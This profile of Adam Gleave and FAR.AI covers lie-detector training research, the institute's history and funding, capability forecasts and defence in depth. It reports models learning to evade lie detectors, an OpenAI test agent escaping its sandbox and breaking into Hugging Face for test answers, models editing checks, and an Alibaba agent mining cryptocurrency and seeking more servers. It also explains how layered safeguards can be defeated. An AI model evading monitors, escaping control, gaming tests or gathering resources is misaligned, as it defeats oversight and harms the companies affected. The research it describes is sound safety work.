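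Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty are still poorly understood, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of common methods by researchers at ETH Zurich. In its experiments, a model's size and starting point mattered most. This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion, but the experiments did not test it directly.

### Training with lie detectors

Gleave's recent work at FAR.AI studies how an error in learned rewards can encourage language models to deceive. If the people judging a model's answers cannot spot a plausible falsehood, they may prefer it to the truth, and training will then reinforce it. A lie detector could warn them, but if training rewards answers that get past the detector, the model may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest.

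*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examined which of these happens. Chris Cundy, a researcher at FAR.AI, devised the procedure it tested, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Developers train a detector on a small set of answers known to be true or deceptive, then run it on the answers that will train the reward model. Expensive, reliable reviewers judge the answers it flags as suspicious, and cheaper reviewers judge the rest.

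For the experiment, Cundy and Gleave created DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks whether an app has had any recent problems. The truthful answer is that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive one is that nothing happened. An answer is labelled deceptive if it contradicts the background facts, regardless of whether a model has intentions.

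Simulated reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but preferred a detected lie only 12% of the time. Undetected lies therefore still earned the highest reward, so the detector had to catch enough lies that undetected ones were too rare for training to reinforce.

The outcome depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers, more than 85% of the final model's answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, compared with 8% when it caught 95%. A method that learns from fixed pairs of answers, and so explores less, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Penalising the model for moving away from its honest starting point also helped. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*, a strong penalty cut deception from as much as 95%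 to about 25% with a detector that caught roughly 68% of lies.

Badly set-up training can therefore teach a model to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. The models they tested were already fairly honest at the start and had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Model size had no clear effect.

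### Larger models and mismatched data

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method becomes safer with larger models. The answer was uncertain because lie detectors tend to work better on larger models, but larger reward models are also better at learning the reviewers' preference for undetected lies. The tests used Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Oskar Hollinsworth led the writing and the work on larger models, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski ran most of the experiments, Cundy was research lead, and Gleave provided direction and supervision.

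With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. With weaker detectors, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies, so the trend does not show that larger reward models resist deception better. The team's analysis suggests that the larger language models made up for this preference because they were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began.

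The team also tried a cheaper version that rejects every suspicious answer instead of sending it to an expert. Once the detector caught at least 90% of lies, both versions left roughly 10–20% of answers deceptive and undetected.

The method became much less practical when the detector's training data did not match the data used to train the model, because the detector raised more false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, when set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on other data flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Undetected deception stayed close to its usual level, but reviewing so many honest answers would cancel the savings that justify the method. In another test, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the truthful answers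 written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The team therefore advises developers to invest in varied, representative training data for the detector before increasing the size of the model.

The study did not include models that reason at length before answering. Lies in DolusChat are also unusually easy to catch, because the conversation always contains the facts that expose them, so a program that only reads the text could find those facts. Detectors that examine a model's internal activity would be most useful when the facts are hidden, but the team has not yet tested the method in that case.

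## Founding and running FAR.AI

FAR.AI, where Gleave and Cundy did the lie-detector work, began as a way to lend engineers to AI safety researchers who had no teams of their own. It now has its own research staff, makes grants, runs a shared workspace in Berkeley and holds events.

### Who founded it

The earliest known grant came in October 2021, when Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for a Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) led by Ethan Perez rather than Gleave. Perez, who was finishing a PhD at New York University, planned to hire and supervise four engineers to study misalignment in language models, where a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Open Philanthropy later added $463,693 over 18 months, also for work led by Perez.

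Gleave became chief executive in January 2022, according to his CV. When the Fund for Alignment Research advertised its first jobs on the Alignment Forum that July, it named Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons of Berkeley and Claudia Shi of Columbia University as its leaders. FAR.AI now lists two co-founders, Gleave and its president, Karl Berzins, whom the 2022 post does not mention.

These accounts are compatible. Perez was the first to have funding for a project under that name, and Gleave became chief executive of the organisation that developed around it. The fund mainly supported the research of the four people who led the organisation in 2022. It is unclear when Berzins joined or how the others divided the early work. Perez kept a connection after the founding, since Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* records $2.4 million for independent researchers mentored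 by him.

### From lending engineers to running an institute

The fund's founders noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no good way to hire them, while many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but could not find a way into the field. The fund recruited, trained and managed engineers and communications staff, then lent them to researchers free of charge. It called this "a technical team as a service". The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an older nonprofit, mostly handled administration for research groups and hired the people they asked for. FAR planned to be more selective, favouring the projects it found most promising if too many researchers wanted its engineers.

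In its July 2022 advertisement for an operations manager, the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) reported having the equivalent of six full-time staff and no operations team. It worked under the legal umbrella of another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, and could hire people only as contractors. One project it offered new engineers was looking for weaknesses in KataGo.

FAR's leaders were also its main clients, so it was close to being a research institute from the start. Grants first funded particular projects and later also the organisation itself. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records $625,000 in December 2022, and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records another $2.16 million over three years. FAR also received funding for activities outside research. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists $1.8 million for events and outreach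 and $1.7 million for FAR Labs, the Berkeley workspace.

FAR.AI also became a funder. According to its *Grantmaking* page, Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million to distribute to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI considered only candidates nominated by trusted experts. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. In 2026 Gleave announced another programme, worth $2 million, for research on improving the safety of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

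The largest expansion followed in 2025, when FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance division and train at least 20 fellows annually. In September 2025, Gleave said he wanted a chief operating officer so that his co-founder could become president and lead more of the non-technical work. Boston Nyer is now chief operating officer. Kellin Pelrine, the Go player who learned to beat KataGo by hand, is head of technology for frontier safety.

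In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could check what an AI developer is doing without seeing its secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) explains that an auditor may want proof that the model now serving customers is the one that passed a safety test. One approach is to log the model's inputs and outputs, run a sample of the inputs again and compare the results. This is difficult because graphics chips can produce slightly different answers when they add the same numbers in a different order. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that gets around this problem.

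In July, nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety organisations attended an Alignment Workshop in Seoul, part of FAR.AI's main series. The talks collected in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) ranged from the internal geometry of neural networks to national regulation. Several speakers worried that existing safety tests become unreliable once a model can detect a test.

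### The strategy and its critics

In *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a September 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz on the AI podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Gleave explained why one nonprofit does all this. He argued that a safety idea must pass through several stages before it protects anyone. Researchers have to show that it works on a small scale, and others have to build a field around it. Engineers must then test it on models close to the most advanced, companies must adopt it, and governments may need to require something at least as good. Most nonprofits, he said, work on one stage and count on somebody else to continue, but often nobody does.

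His main example was the lie-detector research. He hoped to apply the method to large open-weight models, show that it made them less deceptive without making them worse at anything else, and persuade developers that they had no reason not to use it. Governments could then treat it as a benchmark for good practice. The 2026 study tested the method on much larger models, but the false alarms it found gave developers a reason to hesitate. At the Seoul workshop, Cundy described related experiments in which a heavier penalty for deception mostly taught models to hide it, although some settings produced honest work. The method has advanced along the pipeline Gleave described, but regulators could not yet sensibly require it.

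FAR.AI, a team of about 15 researchers, also holds conferences, makes grants and advises governments, so it risks taking on too much. Gleave accepted that specialised organisations can be more focused and that outsiders sometimes find FAR.AI confusing. He compared it to a startup, which has to build a product and sell it at the same time, and said he would welcome competitors so that FAR.AI could do less. The comparison is incomplete, because a startup soon learns that its product has failed when customers refuse to pay, and FAR.AI has no equally clear signal. It aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028 but has not defined a breakthrough. When it announced its new funding, it said that its research had influenced practice at major AI companies but did not specify which practices.

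Dependence on one funder is a more concrete concern. Nine of Open Philanthropy's pre-2025 grants to FAR.AI and its predecessor total about $10.4 million, excluding the $12 million for regranting. FAR.AI says its 2025 commitments came from several sources, including Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and that this variety protects its independence. It did not publish each funder's share, so the largest may still account for most of the money. Gleave told Labenz that FAR.AI was still raising money for a few areas outside its major donors' priorities. A dominant donor can shape an organisation in this way without interfering, because work that fits the donor's priorities is easier to fund.

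FAR.AI is also close to the companies whose products it assesses. It advises developers, invites them to its events and has accepted money from them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to FAR.AI from a fund supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, now manages the fund.

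The best evidence of FAR.AI's independence is its public ranking of commercial models, whose safeguards it tests by attacking them. In July 2026 it reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had withstood a standard set of attacks, while those from Google and xAI had not. Google did badly despite having helped to pay for the fund, though Anthropic and OpenAI had also contributed. FAR.AI mostly used attacks that were already public, which makes the comparison easier for outsiders to check.

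Labenz had asked in 2025 whether FAR.AI might become a private regulator if the law created such a role. Gleave was open to the idea. But he said FAR.AI was on good terms with companies and governments because it had no hard power over them, and an oversight role might make it harder to bring them together. He suggested that it could put its events or its regulatory work into a separate organisation. Without hard power, however, FAR.AI cannot force developers to fix weaknesses. In a second interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, recorded in mid-2026, Gleave said that one developer had dismissed a serious weakness as "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as an emergency.

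### Boards and the AI2050 fellowship

Gleave sits on the boards of three outside organisations: METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own; the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety; and the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research hub. Schmidt Sciences also names him as an adviser to Timaeus, a research group, and to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The Cognitive Revolution still listed his METR seat in mid-2026, while the latest listings of the other two seats date from 2025.

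His AI2050 fellowship, part of a funding round of more than $18 million, pays for research on hidden behaviour in AI models. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes a plan to build models with concealed objectives, then develop tools to find and remove them. Gleave had described similar experiments to Labenz two months earlier. Preliminary results suggested that his team could train a very deceptive model that none of its methods detected. The next step was to find out whether realistic training could produce such a model. If it took contrived training to produce one, he would be fairly confident that the problem would not arise by accident in models of the current size, but he would want to repeat the test as models grew.

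### Three levels of capability

Gleave told Labenz that the word "timelines" causes confusion because people have different systems in mind. He separated three levels and gave each its own forecast.

| Level | What the AI can do | Central estimate, September 2025 | Shorter time he thought possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful tool | Stand in for a technical expert in one field | Already here for persuasion; one to two years for hacking | – |
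| Powerful agent | Carry out a whole cyberattack as well as the best human testers | Five to seven years | Two to three years |
| Powerful organisation | Do everything a medium-sized company does | About 14 years | Five years |

The dangers differ from level to level. People can misuse a powerful tool, but it does little by itself. An agent that can break into computers and copy itself elsewhere has the skills it would need to escape human control. An all-AI organisation could outcompete human-run ones.

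He put the last level so far off because he expected AI's abilities to remain uneven. A company led by people can use AI for whatever it does well, so an all-AI rival has to be good at nearly everything that matters, including vague, long-running tasks such as finding a business idea that works. Models also need far more data than people do to learn a skill. Gleave compared them to brilliant graduates who can read the company's documents but never get beyond their first day at work. He had pointed to a similar weakness in 2019, shortly before GPT-3. This time he allowed that a new design could make models learn much more efficiently.

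Gleave's forecast for agents soon looked too slow. In mid-2026, less than a year after the interview, an OpenAI agent undergoing tests found an unknown flaw in widely used software, escaped from its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. It had completed much of an attack that Gleave expected to be five to seven years away, and sooner than even his shorter estimate. But the agent did not demonstrate everything in his definition, which included spreading between systems and copying itself out, and OpenAI had removed the agent's safeguards against hacking.

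Gleave was not surprised by the agent's motive. He told The Cognitive Revolution that models had been cheating on tests for years, usually in harmless ways such as editing the checks on their own code, but that this one could do real damage. He was more troubled that Hugging Face had apparently noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and called the episode a massive failure of control and internal monitoring. In some ways he considered an earlier case at Alibaba a closer call. An agent called ROME had used the company's training servers to mine cryptocurrency and tried to rent more servers elsewhere, which looked more like an attempt to gather resources.

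### Can imperfect defences add up?

In the 2025 interview, Gleave said that researchers had predicted some of this behaviour, such as deception and cheating for rewards, perhaps ten years earlier. He had hoped these problems would not materialise, but he said that they now had and that people were getting used to them. He also described a model that his team had trained to hide its abilities. It began to refer to itself in the third person as "Stein", a name that was not in the training data. The quirk was harmless, but he took it as a sign of how poorly anyone understands these systems.

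He was still cautiously optimistic, mainly because of defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of getting past each safeguard. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting past three of them is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. With five, it is one in ten billion.

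The arithmetic also holds only if the attacker cannot tell which safeguard stopped the attack. Gleave compared this to a PIN. A 12-digit code has a trillion possibilities, but if the lock reveals which digits are wrong, a thief needs at most ten tries for each digit, or 120 in all. Real safeguards often fail to meet both conditions. Developers tend to build several of them from the same model, so one trick may defeat them all, and some systems reveal in their responses which safeguard blocked the attack.

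FAR.AI had already broken the defences of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gleave blamed faulty implementation more than the methods, and criticised developers for adding safeguards only when a dangerous model was almost ready for release. Labenz was less hopeful, and cited the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks defence in depth gains a little time at best. On that view, a clever enough AI would find an attack nobody had anticipated, wait until it was confident of winning, and then defeat all the layers of defence together.

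Gleave replied that developers could get a warning by training a copy of the model to attack their defences. That would show what the model is capable of, even if nobody could tell whether the original was honest. He was more confident about a single AI with one chance and no memory between sessions than about thousands of agents working inside a company with few checks. He also doubted that these methods would be enough for AI far beyond human-level intelligence, because people could no longer judge its work reliably.

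After a decade of mostly expecting attackers to stay ahead, Gleave had become more optimistic about one part of the problem by mid-2026. He told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders now seemed to have the advantage in stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests. An attacker has to keep the model cooperating over thousands of words without any monitor noticing, which is much harder than tricking an image classifier once. This problem is narrower than the general robustness he had been pessimistic about in his 2023 essay, and it excludes open-weight models, which FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break.

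In Seoul that July, Gleave cautioned that although FAR.AI's testers now rarely got through all the defences of a leading commercial model, they often found that every layer except one had failed. Such a system depends on its last layer, which one new technique could defeat. Gleave wants a technical standard that would give more than 99% confidence that a system is safe. Engineers would build the system from parts they can test separately, state its safety properties in advance and test whether they hold, and examine its internal activity as well as its output. He admitted that nobody yet knows how to achieve reliability, and that serious failures are too rare for ordinary testing to measure well.

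### Risk, China and cooperation between companies

In the mid-2026 interview, Gleave put the existential risk from AI over the next few decades at about 10%. He thought careful engineering, a good safety culture and proper testing before each release could reduce it to about 1% without any major research breakthrough. He called much of the remaining danger an own goal, since the companies could afford the precautions and mostly knew what they were. The 10% estimate is not comparable with his 2019 estimates, which were not about catastrophe.

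One such precaution is to remove dangerous material, like research on biological weapons, from a model's training data. Gleave said that several studies supported the method but that developers were reluctant to alter the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI planned to test it at about $100,000 per run for a smaller model and $2 million for one with 120 billion parameters.

He thought that the United States and China could agree on common safety standards, perhaps by making access to each other's markets depend on them. Neither government wants terrorists to get help with weapons. Better safeguards on American commercial models would also push misuse towards open-weight models, most of which come from China. He was much more doubtful about a joint pause, which he considered unstable and politically difficult.

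The AI companies were already finding it hard to cooperate. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that developers warn one another before training models that reason in a form people cannot read, since reading a model's reasoning is one of the best ways to catch deception. Many developers objected that a warning would give away commercial secrets, even though it would not have revealed how the new models worked. Gleave concluded that an outside party would probably have to step in.
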